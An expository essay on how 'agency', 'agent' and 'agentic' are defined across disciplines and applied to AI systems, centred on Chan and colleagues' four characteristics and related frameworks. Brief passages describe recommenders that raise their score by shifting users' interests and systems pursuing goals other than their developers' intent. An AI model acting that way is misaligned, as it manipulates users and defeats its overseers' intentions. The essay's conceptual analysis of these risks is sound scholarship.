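# Agency, agent and agentic as terms for algorithmic systems

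## What agency means in philosophy, social science, economics and computing

In everyday English, agency is the ability to take actions or affect outcomes, and an agent is whoever or whatever acts. Companies now use the adjective "agentic" for software that carries out whole tasks with little supervision. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way of using all three words for such software. Under this proposal, an algorithmic system, meaning a working system built around computer algorithms, can have more or less agency. The proposal covers only algorithmic systems and does not define agency for people or for things in general. Other writers object to treating agency as a matter of degree, to limiting the proposal to algorithmic systems, or to the idea that software has agency at all.

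The word "agent" is difficult partly because several disciplines already used it. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that definitions of "agent" and "agency" vary, as do the purposes behind them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, the earliest known English use of "agent" comes from an alchemical treatise of 1471, where it meant a force capable of acting on matter. Chemists and makers of cleaning products still use the word this way. In that sense, anything that causes a change is an agent, so the word excludes almost nothing, and each discipline narrowed it.

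A user tells a flight-booking program that she has to be in Lisbon by Thursday evening and will pay up to €300. The program searches several airlines, selects an itinerary, pays with her card and sends her the confirmation. A philosopher, a sociologist, an economist and a computer scientist could agree on every fact about this program and still disagree about whether it is an agent.

### Acting for a reason, and acting within a structure

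Most philosophers of action start from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry calls the standard conception, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's work of 1957 and Donald Davidson's of 1963. It defines agency as the capacity to act intentionally, which at least typically means acting for a reason, with a goal and some idea of how to reach it. If someone turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar she doesn't know about, alerting the burglar is still something she did, because it either is the same event as her intentional flick of the switch or follows from it. An event that involves no intention is a mere happening. The conception leaves open what it is to have an intention. Davidson added a causal theory, now the standard one, on which beliefs, desires and intentions must cause the action in the right way. He thought that only creatures with language have such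 attitudes. Other philosophers find this too demanding and accept more basic kinds of agency in organisms that have no mental representations. Whether the flight program has agency therefore depends on whether it bought the ticket for a reason or the only reasons involved were the traveller's and the programmers', and philosophers disagree about that.

Sociologists contrast agency with social structure, the institutions, norms and networks of relationships that shape what people do. *Agency as conversion process* (Bazzani, 2022) calls the notion "slippery" and says the term generally refers to the forces that enhance, shape or oppose the influence of structure. *What Is Agency?* (Emirbayer and Mische, 1998), perhaps the most detailed attempt at a definition, describes human agency as people's engagement over time with the structures around them, which both reproduces and transforms those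 structures. It divides agency into three elements, which can be illustrated by a traveller booking a flight. Habit reactivates past patterns of thought and action, as when she chooses her usual airline. Imagination projects possible futures, such as staying the weekend. Judgment weighs the options in the present situation, such as a cheap fare against a tight connection. Every concrete action involves all three, in varying proportions.

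Emirbayer and Mische ground this capacity in the human self, which they describe as a kind of internal conversation. They concede in a footnote that firms and states do not fit easily unless a theorist gives them the same standing as natural persons. Software would presumably need the same standing. A sociologist of this school would look for agency in the traveller first, and would probably count the booking program among her circumstances, alongside the fare rules and the airline's monopoly on the route. Emirbayer and Mische do allow for degrees of agency, since actors can have more or less room for manoeuvre and be more or less inventive. But the degree depends on the situation as well as the person, so someone may be very inventive at work and much less so at a border checkpoint.

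### The agent as someone's delegate

In economics, *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more persons, the principals, engage another person, the agent, to perform a service that involves delegating some decision-making authority. The definition sets no condition on the agent's mind or abilities, so "agent" here names a role. The same estate agent is an agent when she acts for the owner of a flat and a principal when she hires a lawyer.

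The role interests economists because delegation goes wrong in a predictable way. Jensen and Meckling argue that if both parties look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. Eisenhardt (1989), in *Agency Theory*, identifies two conditions behind the problem: the parties' goals conflict, and the principal cannot easily or cheaply verify what the agent is doing. If either condition is absent, the problem mostly disappears, because an agent who shares the principal's goals needs no watching and a principal who can see everything can pay for the right behaviour. When both are present, the agent may slack (moral hazard) or may have claimed skills that the principal could not check (adverse selection).

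Jensen and Meckling add up the damage:

agency costs = monitoring costs + bonding costs + residual loss

Suppose the traveller hires a human travel agent. She spends €10 worth of her own time checking fares, which is monitoring. The travel agent pays €5 for insurance that compensates her if he breaks his promises, which is bonding. He still picks a ticket that leaves her €20 worse off than the one she would have chosen if she knew what he knows, which is the residual loss. The relationship costs €35 in total, and usually no arrangement can reduce this to zero.

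Eisenhardt also discusses programmability, the degree to which someone can specify the agent's proper behaviour in advance. A shop cashier's job is far more programmable than a technology entrepreneur's. The more of the job the principal can specify beforehand, the easier the work is to check. In the least programmable jobs, the principal can state only the result she wants and has to leave the method to the agent.

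Chan and colleagues draw on this relation, with humans as the principal and algorithmic systems as the agent. The flight program fits fairly well, because the traveller has handed over a choice without saying how to make it, and she never sees the itineraries that the program discarded. An economist who reads the 1976 definition strictly could still object that its parties are persons under a contract, and the program is neither a person nor a party to a contract. On that reading, the agent is the company that runs the program, whose interest in airline commissions may well differ from the traveller's interest in a cheap seat. Chan and colleagues reply in effect that it makes sense to speak of the incentives of an algorithmic system itself. The strict reader can accept this and still distinguish an incentive produced by training from the self-interest of a contracting party.

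### What computer scientists call an agent

Computer science has the most generous definition of the four fields. For Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a widely used textbook, an agent is anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it. Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides based on the book, gives humans, robots, software robots and thermostats as examples, and states the idea as a function:

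f : P* → A

Here P* is the set of all possible percept histories (a history is everything the agent has taken in so far), and A is the set of actions open to the agent. An agent is in effect a rule that pairs each history with an action. The textbook's simple example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. If the history consists of the single percept "square A, dirty", the action is to suck; if it is "square A, clean", the action is to move right. By this definition, the flight program and the thermostat in the traveller's hall are both agents. The definition gives engineers a common format for describing very different machines, but it is little use for distinguishing agents from other things.

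Their definition of a *rational* agent is narrower. For every possible sequence of percepts, a rational agent selects the action that is expected to score best on a performance measure that someone has to supply, given the evidence from those percepts and whatever knowledge its designers built in. If the measure for the flight program is arrival by Thursday evening at the lowest fare, a program that has found a suitable €120 ticket but buys the €280 one is an agent, but not a rational one.

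Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from numerical rewards. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines the agent as the learner and decision maker, and the environment as everything outside it. The agent repeatedly selects an action, the environment responds with a new situation and a reward, and the agent seeks to maximise reward over time. The boundary between them depends on what the agent controls, much more than on physical hardware. Sutton and Barto place even the computation of the reward in the environment, because the agent cannot alter it at will, and they warn that an agent in their sense is not like a whole animal or robot. They also hold that a goal should specify what to achieve and leave open how. In the flight case, the agent is only the part of the program that selects the next step, while the airline's website and the balance on the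 card belong to the environment.

By the 1990s, so many people were building "agents" that the word's loose meaning had become awkward. In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) report the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question of what an agent is embarrasses researchers in agent-based computing just as the question of what intelligence is embarrasses those in AI. Wooldridge and Jennings feared that "agent" might become a "noise" term, and they sorted its uses into two notions.

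The weak notion defines an agent as a computer system with four properties. It is autonomous, meaning that it operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state. It has social ability, meaning that it exchanges messages with other agents and perhaps with people. It is reactive, meaning that it perceives its surroundings and responds in good time to changes. It is also pro-active, meaning that it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals. The strong notion keeps all four properties and adds that engineers conceive of the system, or build it, in terms normally reserved for humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Since conceiving of the system in these terms is enough, it can qualify because its designers find it convenient to describe its internal records as beliefs, which leaves open the philosophical question of whether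 it believes anything.

Authors also differ on the terms they use to define agents, such as autonomy. A script that buys a train ticket to Frankfurt every Sunday night runs without anyone's intervention, so it meets most of Wooldridge and Jennings's definition of autonomy. Russell and Norvig, in a later edition of their textbook, say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts and learning. By that definition, the script has almost no autonomy.

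### Systems and the models inside them

A language model is a trained mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next fragment of a word. Repeated use of it produces sentences. On its own, it cannot contact an airline. Behind a chat window, it can suggest an itinerary that the traveller then books herself. When the same model is connected to a browser, a payment account and a shell (a program that runs typed commands on a computer), other software carries out the commands in its text, and the purchase can go through while the traveller is asleep. A third arrangement keeps these tools but holds every payment until she clicks to approve it. The model is identical in all three cases, but what it can bring about differs, so a question about the agency of "the model" has no stable answer.

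This is why the rest of the discussion takes the algorithmic system as its unit, including the tools, permissions and conditions of deployment as well as the trained model. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) makes the same choice in cataloguing 67 agentic products and open-source projects as they stood at the end of 2024. It describes a typical AI agent as a large general-purpose model combined with "scaffolding", the surrounding software that supplies planning, memory and tools. It excludes bare language models and gives a named product one entry even where users could run it on models from rival companies, so changing the model does not create a new agent. The model still matters, since a weak one in the same scaffolding will get the traveller's dates wrong, but how much its strengths matter depends on what the whole system can do with them.

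### More agentic than what?

Wooldridge and Jennings open their survey with imagined scenes, including one about a digital assistant. When an email arrives saying that a conference has accepted its user's paper, the assistant searches the travel databases without being asked and presents a summary of the cheapest and most convenient options. The user then decides what to buy. The flight program, by contrast, waits for a request and then spends the user's money.

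It is hard to say which of the two programs is more agentic, because the assistant shows more initiative and the flight program does more without human intervention. Wooldridge and Jennings list both initiative and independence but don't explain how to weigh one against the other. Russell and Norvig's definition covers both programs equally. The standard philosophical conception sets a condition that a being either meets or fails, so it doesn't provide degrees of agency. An economist could say that the traveller has delegated more authority to the flight program, but that describes an arrangement rather than the program itself, and she could revoke the authority without changing the code.

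People still compare systems by how much agency they have, and sometimes they have to. Casper and colleagues excluded products without a "meaningfully higher degree of agency" than ChatGPT-4o, a chatbot that could already search the web. IBM's WatsonX was among the products they excluded. They judged agency by four characteristics that Chan and colleagues had proposed: how much a system can do without detailed instructions, how directly it acts, how far it behaves as if it had a goal, and how far ahead it plans. But Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, think that talk of "increasing" agency in an AI model is nonsensical. Someone who calls one system more agentic than another might mean that it needs fewer instructions, that fewer people check its actions before they take effect, or that it has more of some single quantity to which both of these contribute. The older definitions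 do not settle which of these the speaker means, or whether such a quantity exists.

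## The 2023 characterisation: a property, a role and four characteristics

Chan and colleagues wrote for researchers who study how algorithms harm people in areas such as health care, finance and policing. They had documented many harms from systems already in use, and some had begun to call for anticipating harms as well as reacting to them. Chan and colleagues responded by anticipating harms from systems that work out for themselves how to do what people ask, and they needed a word for what was new about such systems.

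Chan and colleagues chose "agency" to counter a belief they considered fairly common, that developers fully control how their systems behave. They quote Johnson and Verdicchio, who claimed in 2017 that the people who design computational artefacts control what those artefacts do, and Wieringa, who in 2020 described algorithms as "basically instructions fed to a computer". They accept that Wieringa's description is accurate for many purposes. It fits poorly where a system learns, because engineers then supply a learning method and an objective, and training produces the behaviour. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a match where move 37 of one game seemed to make no sense. Nobody had told the program to play that move, and it wasn't a malfunction. Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from bugs because a system with agency can surprise its developers while working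 as well as they had hoped.

"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" also argues that such systems are likely to spread. A system with more agency needs less human attention, so it is often cheaper to run, and armies and laboratories have other reasons to want one. The paper argues that people who rule out machine agency in advance won't be able to recognise when they are handing their own agency over to machines.

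### A property that varies and a role that someone assigns

Chan and colleagues use "agency" for the property, "agent" for the role and "agentic" as the adjective, so a system with a degree of agency is to some extent an agent, or agentic. They offer a characterisation instead of a yes-or-no definition because a system does not have to pass a threshold before one can ask how much agency it has.

The property belongs to the whole system, so the flight program has less of it when the traveller has to approve each payment, even though the model is the same. Anyone who calls a product highly agentic should therefore say which deployment they mean.

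In the role sense, a program is an agent because someone has given it a task, as with an estate agent. A program can have this role with almost none of the property, as an automatic reply does when it answers a shop's email for the shopkeeper. A capable system that nobody has given anything to do might have the abilities but not the role. Chan and colleagues don't discuss such cases, and their phrase "to some extent an agent" suggests that they treat the role, like the property, as a matter of degree. This may make most sense if the degree depends on how much people delegate.

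Other writers on agentic AI use the same words without the idea of delegation. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) treats agency as an intrinsic capacity and an agent as any entity that shows it. On a strict reading, the approval button does not change the flight program's agency, because the program is as capable as before and only has less opportunity to act.

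The delegating party comes from economists' principal-agent theory, which Chan and colleagues say gives the intuition behind their account. They match directness of impact to the agent acting on the principal's behalf, long-term planning to the principal having goals that may lie far in the future, and underspecification (the low end of what Eisenhardt called programmability) to the principal not telling the agent how to do the job.

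Chan and colleagues link goal-directedness to Russell and Norvig's rational agent, which selects actions to maximise a performance measure. They don't link it to any part of the theory, although the agent's separate incentives are an obvious counterpart. They mention predictive algorithms that, depending on how engineers train them, can have an incentive to shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them. A company that wanted accurate recommendations would then have an agent that pursued a good score by changing users' interests, much as the human travel agent might prefer the airline that pays him commission.

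### The four characteristics

Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal set by its operators or designers without concrete instructions on how to do so. The script that buys a train ticket every Sunday night ranks very low, because its author wrote out every step, and it would probably fail if the railway redesigned its website. AdA, a learning system that Chan and colleagues single out, ranks high because it adapts to unfamiliar problems in a three-dimensional world about as quickly as people do, without human instructions for solving them. One could judge a system by keeping the goal fixed, removing instructions a few at a time and noting when it stops succeeding.

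Underspecification here means how little guidance a system can manage with. The name is slightly misleading because it sounds like a fault in the instructions. Giving a pocket calculator an underspecified task does not give it any agency. Chan and colleagues add that a system with less guidance has more possible solutions to search through, and may find some that no human would have.

"Underspecification" also has an older technical meaning. Chan and colleagues cite D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), who apply the term to the process that produces a model in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. In their sense, a problem is underspecified if many different solutions solve it equally well. For example, x + y = 10 is solved by 3 and 7, by 5 and 5, and by infinitely many other pairs. A training process is underspecified if it could return many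 different models that do equally well on test data of the same kind as its training data. D'Amour and colleagues checked for this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records by varying choices that should not matter, such as the random seed, a number that fixes the arbitrary starting point of training. In every area, the resulting models matched one another on ordinary test data but diverged on stress tests, which probe behaviour under conditions that matter in practice.

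D'Amour and colleagues describe a defect in how people make models, while Chan and colleagues describe an ability of a finished system. A classifier of medical scans can come from a very underspecified training process and have almost no agency, since it only labels the images that a doctor gives it. Both senses share the idea that stating an objective leaves open how a system will meet it. The argument against full developer control rests mainly on this idea, because a developer who states only the objective hasn't chosen among the ways of meeting it.

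Directness of impact is the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening. A chatbot that suggests an itinerary has little of it, because nothing happens until the traveller acts on the suggestion. The learning systems that Google and DeepMind use to control cooling equipment have a lot. To judge directness, one traces the path from a system's output to its effect and counts the points at which a person has to act or could step in. This requires reading permissions and approval settings more than testing intelligence. It also requires watching what people do, because an approval that users click through without reading involves little human intervention. The size of the effect is not part of the definition, so a thermostat that switches on a boiler acts as directly as a program that sells a million shares.

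Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. A bare language model is plausibly low in goal-directedness, because it continues a recipe as a recipe and a sonnet as a sonnet, and there is no one quantity that all its writing obviously increases. AlphaGo is high in goal-directedness, because its moves make sense as attempts to win. One could test for goal-directedness by changing a system's circumstances. If the system keeps finding new routes to the same result after someone blocks the old ones, that is evidence that it is goal-directed and that the result is its goal.

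Long-term planning is the degree to which designers built or trained a system to make decisions that depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal, to make predictions over a long horizon, or both. A video recommender trained only to predict the next click has little of it. One trained by reinforcement learning to keep users engaged over months has more, because a recommendation it makes now can increase its reward later. Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy at human level, has still more, since it must negotiate with other players in ordinary language and coordinate moves with them over many turns. Training records provide some of the evidence, since they can show over what period the engineers counted rewards and whether an earlier choice affected the value of a later one.

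Because prediction alone is enough for this characteristic, a climate model that predicts conditions up to 2100 also ranks high on it, which seems odd for something that takes no actions. Chan and colleagues can reply that the characteristics tend to increase agency particularly in combination, and the climate model has little of the other three.

### Behaviour, design and ability

The four definitions concern different kinds of fact. Underspecification is about what a system can do, and directness is about the effects of its actions in a given deployment. Goal-directedness is about how the system behaves, regardless of what its makers intended. Long-term planning is about what its makers designed or trained it to do.

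The "as if" in goal-directedness is useful because an observer can apply it without knowing whether a machine really has goals and without access to the training records. It also covers a system that pursues something other than what its developers wanted, which is the sort of system Chan and colleagues worry about and which a definition based on design would exclude.

The definition of long-term planning has no "as if", which makes it hard to apply to language models. Developers trained the early ones only to predict the next fragment of text. Researchers then found that adding "let's think step-by-step" to a request greatly improved the models' reasoning through a sequence of steps. Nobody had trained the models to plan, so on a strict reading of the definition, the discovery added nothing to their long-term planning. Yet Chan and colleagues cite it under the heading of "emergent agency",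 meaning agency that arises from general improvements without anyone deliberately building it in. Their discussion is therefore broader than their definition. They could say that "trained to" covers any ability that training produced, but it would then be simpler to define long-term planning by what the system can do.

In *The AI Agent Index*, Casper and colleagues keep the names of the four characteristics but reword the definitions. They say a system has long-term planning if it can reason about how to approach a problem, construct a plan and execute it step by step. This settles whether the language models qualify, and an outsider can check it by running the system. It also excludes the climate model, which executes nothing. But a game-playing program that learned far-sighted behaviour in training and never constructs an explicit plan might no longer qualify.

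The other changes are smaller. The definition of goal-directedness no longer includes the word "quantifiable", which suits systems that take their goals in ordinary language, since few people could quantify a goal such as a good holiday. Directness requires only that a system's actions "can" affect the world with little or no human mediation. This leaves unclear whether a flight-booking program counts as direct if it could pay unaided but its owner has set it to ask first. The 2023 wording handles this case better because it concerns what the program's actions do in a given deployment.

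### From a search engine to a research agent

Chan and colleagues illustrate increasing agency with the task of compiling a literature review. Someone using a search engine decides each step: she types the queries, opens promising results, reads the papers, checks their bibliographies, records what is relevant and edits the text. Given only the topic, a more agentic system would look through related work on the internet without further help. The user would not need to say which papers were relevant, and might not be able to.

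Their example of a real system was *WebGPT* (2021), a question-answering program with access to a browser, which they thought could do this "to some extent". By 2026 companies were selling systems much closer to the description. In *Deep Research Max*, Haas and Tadepalli (2026) announce two Google research agents that search the web and a customer's own files and write reports with citations. A customer's software starts the work with a single request. Haas and Tadepalli suggest running the slower, more thorough agent every night so that analysts have its reports in the morning. They work for Google, so their praise of the reports' quality should be treated with caution, but the system's inputs and outputs are easy to check. The first sample request in Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, is one sentence asking for research into the history of Google's AI chips.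 The agent then plans the work, searches, reads and writes, which can take several minutes.

Compared with the search engine, this agent ranks far higher on underspecification, since the user gives a topic and no method. It also ranks higher on long-term planning, because what it reads early on affects what it looks for next. Its behaviour makes sense as an attempt to produce one thing, a report. Directness is higher too, since no human chooses the queries or the sources. But the output is still a document, and in the nightly example it has little effect until an analyst reads it and makes a decision. If the customer connected the agent to a trading account, directness would rise sharply and the other three characteristics would stay much the same.

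The documentation also describes a setting called collaborative planning. With it on, the agent proposes a plan, which the user can edit over several exchanges and must approve before the agent proceeds. The same agent therefore has less agency with the setting on than with it off. The user can also switch off web access and confine the agent to her own files, so she keeps some of the control over sources that Chan and colleagues expected her to lose. This control is optional, and someone who schedules the agent to run overnight has presumably chosen not to use it.

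### Why a factory robot can be autonomous without agency

People often call such systems "autonomous", but Chan and colleagues distinguish that word from "agentic". They use the roboticist George Bekey's definition of autonomy as the ability to operate without a human operator for a protracted period. Of their four characteristics, autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact, though it overlaps somewhat with the other three. They find the word intuitive and often useful, but think it combines things they want to keep separate.

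Many factory robots, for example, run for long periods with no operator, but they stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. Chan and colleagues conclude that these robots "are autonomous but do not have agency".

This passage is hard to reconcile with the rest of their account. They say elsewhere that agency comes in degrees, but here they say that a machine has none. If autonomy is closest to directness, the robot should rank high on directness, because it welds the car door without human intervention. And the reasons they give, confinement to a factory and effects limited to the intended product, don't match any of the four characteristics. The most charitable reading is probably that the robot has very little agency because engineers have programmed each movement, which puts it near zero on underspecification. The confinement would then matter as a sign that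 the robot does only what its makers specified. Chan and colleagues draw a similar line between their subject and earlier research on automated decision-making, saying that "agency" emphasises the lack of low-level instructions. On this reading, a robot that worked out for itself how to assemble an unfamiliar product would have more agency, even if it remained confined to the factory.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) starts from the same robotics definition but distinguishes agency from autonomy differently. It defines agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, where "intention" means only some impetus for action, so that machines can have one. Autonomy is the extent to which developers design a system to operate without its user's involvement. In the paper's example, a program that runs unsupervised in the background all day with only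 a calculator as a tool has low agency and high autonomy. A program that has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy than the first.

Chan and colleagues would presumably agree about the calculator program, which resembles their factory robot. The two groups disagree about the effect of adding an approval step, such as making the flight program ask before it pays. For Feng and colleagues, this lowers the program's autonomy but not its agency, because it still has the same tools and can still form the same plans. For Chan and colleagues, the approval step lowers directness of impact, and therefore agency. Feng and colleagues separate the two terms because they see agency and autonomy as separate means of governing agents, the first by restricting a program's tools and the second by requiring it to consult its user. Chan and colleagues want a single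 word for how far events have moved out of human control, so it makes sense for them to count the approval step.

Later work has not consistently kept this distinction. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the next edition of the index by Casper and colleagues, cites Chan and colleagues among the sources for its criteria but uses a different list of four: autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction and generality. This makes autonomy one of the conditions of agency. Much of the older content remains under other names. Generality includes underspecified instructions, and goal complexity includes long-term planning.

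Staufer and colleagues also replace degrees with minimum requirements, because they had to decide which products to include. A product had to be able to make at least three tool calls reliably on its own, given a high-level task without step-by-step instructions. It also needed permission to change things on a computer and the ability to choose its tools. These requirements are much easier to apply than "to some extent". But three tool calls is a convenient cutoff, and nothing in the 2023 characterisation suggests that a system that can make only two has a different property.

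### Consciousness, moral agency and a restatement in 2026

Chan and colleagues state that their paper is not about the moral agency or consciousness of machines. A system could have a great deal of agency in their sense without being rational or having the emotions and subjective experience, such as pleasure, pain or embarrassment, that some philosophers connect with agency. They also separate agency from responsibility, which they say remains with people.

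Tegan Maharaj, one of the co-authors, defended the same position in May 2026 at a symposium on agency held by IVADO, a Canadian AI research consortium. Facal (2026) reports in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that the organisers asked Maharaj's panel whether agency needs consciousness or whether behavioural properties are enough. Maharaj argued that many disagreements about AI agency are problems of translation between philosophical and technical vocabularies, and that researchers should spell out what they mean by a word and how they measure it. She again presented agency as a matter of degree. In her view, the forms of agency that matter in many questions of governance and safety don't require consciousness, which is much harder to put into technical terms because it has no widely accepted computational equivalent.

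The characteristics in Facal's summary are goal-directedness, long-term planning, direct impact on the world and "behavioural flexibility". The last replaces "underspecification", the 2023 term, and may be Maharaj's own revision or the rapporteur's paraphrase. There is a case for the change, since "behavioural flexibility" describes the system, while "underspecification" sounds like a description of the instructions. But the meaning shifts a little. A program with detailed rules for a thousand situations could vary its behaviour a great deal and look flexible, yet still depend entirely on being told how to act.

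Facal records that participants in her panel did not agree on whether functional similarities are enough to justify using words like "agency" for machines at all.

### Agenticness

Later in 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI published their own graded notion, which they called agenticness. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, they define it as how far a system can reach complex goals in complicated settings, while adapting, "with limited direct supervision". They cite Chan and colleagues in explaining that agenticness is a property, not a category. Like Chan and colleagues, they see no clear line between agents and other AI systems, and they set aside consciousness. They also set aside moral patienthood (whether a system's interests matter morally) and self-motivation.

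The 2023 characterisation breaks agenticness into four components. Goal complexity is how challenging the system's goals would be for a human and how wide a range of goals it can achieve. A system that answers analytical questions about law and programming has more of it than one that only sorts the questions by subject. Environmental complexity is how complicated the settings are in which the system can succeed, so an expert at every board game has more of it than an expert at chess alone. Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected, and a human customer-service representative has more of it than a rule-based system. Independent execution is how far the system can reliably reach its goals with limited human intervention. A car that drives itself in some conditions has more of it than one that needs a driver throughout.

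Shavit and colleagues' independent execution resembles directness of impact, and their adaptability resembles underspecification. The main difference is that they count difficulty. An expert chess program ranks well on two of the 2023 characteristics because it is highly goal-directed and plans ahead, but by their measure it ranks below a program that plays every board game. They also give more weight to success, since all four of their components concern what a system can achieve or handle. Their claim that agenticness is conceptually distinct from performance on a given task and from general ability is hard to maintain when one component is the range of goals a system can achieve and another is how reliably it achieves them.

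The difference between agenticness and agency affects which systems look worrying. A program that misinterprets half its instructions but has full access to a bank account has low agenticness, because it seldom achieves anything complex. Its actions still affect the world without a human intermediary, which Chan and colleagues would count towards its agency.

Other writers soon took up OpenAI's definition. Wissuchek and Zschech use OpenAI's term to describe agency along a spectrum. According to *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted* (2025), a nonprofit advocacy group adopted the definition under the name "agenticity", and people working in public policy have since cited the group's version. The group added a second term, "agentiality", for the degree to which the user has authorised the system to represent her. This separates the property from the role more clearly than Chan and colleagues did.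 A program that books flights expertly but takes its instructions from an airline would rank high on agenticity and low on agentiality, because the traveller never authorised it to act for her.

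## Definitions for any entity, based on whether goals explain its behaviour

Chan and colleagues judge goal-directedness, one of their four characteristics, by whether an algorithmic system acts as if it had an objective. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had proposed a similar test for any entity long before. He considered an entity an agent to the extent that people can explain or predict what it does by treating it as having goals and beliefs about how to reach them. The test applies regardless of what the entity is made of, so it covers people, bees, companies, flight-booking programs and stones.

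Dennett's intentional stance is a way of predicting what a thing will do by treating it "as if it were a rational agent" whose beliefs and desires govern its choices (quoted in Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018, *Agents and Devices*). An observer works out what the thing would believe, given what it has encountered, and what it would want, then predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true.

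*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) describes Dennett's two alternatives to the intentional stance, the physical stance and the design stance. Taking the physical stance towards the flight program means calculating the voltages in its chips. Taking the design stance means reading the code and assuming that it works as the programmer intended. Someone who takes the intentional stance assumes that the program wants the cheapest ticket that arrives by Thursday and has found one for €120, and so predicts that it will buy that one. This prediction takes a few seconds and will usually be right, even if the person making it has never seen the code.

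Dennett thought such predictions work because they rely on real patterns in behaviour. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he argued that a pattern exists in some data if the data can be described more compactly than by listing them piece by piece. An observer who could calculate the path of every particle in the computer could predict the purchase. But if she never thought in terms of goals, she would miss that the program would have bought the same ticket through a different website, and that a human travel agent with the same instructions would probably have bought it too. That regularity exists whether or not anyone notices it. Dennett also accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour without either being wrong.

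Some writers accept the intentional stance only as a practical strategy. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, holds that the stance has no implications for what a system is really like, and warns against treating intentional-looking behaviour as evidence of real intentions. The warning is sensible if "real intentions" means something beyond a pattern of behaviour. But if attributing a goal to a program correctly predicts its behaviour in thousands of new situations, that success still needs an explanation.

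### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the stance into a calculation. They begin with three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict the parabolic path of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves that path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near 20°" are about equally simple. A mechanical description of the network that chooses AlphaGo's moves would be an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

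In their terms, a device is anything that an observer describes by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent is anything that she describes by the objective it pursues. The observer considers many possible devices and many possible goals, each with a weight for how plausible it was beforehand. If she starts with equal odds on "agent" and "device", Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

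A is the weighted average probability of the observed behaviour under the agent hypotheses, and D is the same average under the device hypotheses.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An experimenter could steer a triangle along any path, so the test assessed the path regardless of what produced it. A device's next move could depend only on its last move and the contents of the cell ahead, which still allowed more than 100 trillion rules. An agent had the goal of reaching one of the four balloons and usually took a best step towards it, with some rate of error. The scores below are negative logarithms of probability, so a lower score means a better prediction, and each point of difference changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

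| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | almost 0 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | over 0.99 |
| To a balloon by a slow route | 83.5 | 72.0 | over 0.99 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | almost 0 |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | almost 1 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

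The slow route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. The calculation still classified it as an agent's path, because the balloon was hard to reach and no simple reaction to walls would have led there. It classified the random path as a device's only because agent and device were the two options, and both explained the path poorly.

For the path on which the triangle changed direction, the result depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. The agent score of 30.3 comes from a version of the model in which agents can change their goals. When Orseau and colleagues required an agent to keep one goal throughout, its score on the same path was 92.1, much worse than the device's 64.5, and the odds favoured "device" by about a trillion to one.

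### A worked example with invented numbers

A smaller case makes the arithmetic visible. An object on a grid can move in four directions, and it takes ten steps north. The agent hypothesis has 20 equally likely goals, and an agent takes the best step towards its goal with probability 0.8 each time. Suppose that going north is the best step throughout for only one of these goals, and that the other 19 add almost nothing. The agent hypothesis then gives the path a probability of

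0.8¹⁰ / 20 ≈ 0.0054

If the only possible device moves at random, the device hypothesis gives the path a probability of 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. If the agent and device hypotheses start out equally likely, the probability that the entity is an agent, given this path, is over 0.999.

Now suppose the observer adds a device that always goes north, with a weight of 0.01 among the devices. This device predicts the path perfectly, so the device hypothesis now gives the path a probability of about 0.01. The probability of "agent" falls to 0.0054 / (0.0054 + 0.01), or about 0.35.

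More evidence can reverse this again. Someone puts a wall in front of the object, and it steps sideways to get round, which the always-north device could not have done. If an agent would have gone left or right with probability 0.4 each, the probability of "agent" goes back above 0.999. A sceptic could then propose a device that goes north and sidesteps walls, and would need a new obstacle to test that.

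Orseau and colleagues consider whether the observer could avoid these choices by admitting every device that a computer could simulate and giving longer programs less weight, but they find a difficulty. A program that contains a planner and a goal is itself a device, so the device description of any agent is longer than its agent description by at most a fixed amount, the length of the planner. They suggest also penalising devices for computing time. But their scheme doesn't penalise agents for the time spent planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose a handicap for agents, which someone has to set. They call the resulting probability subjective and say that it includes the observer's biases and background knowledge.

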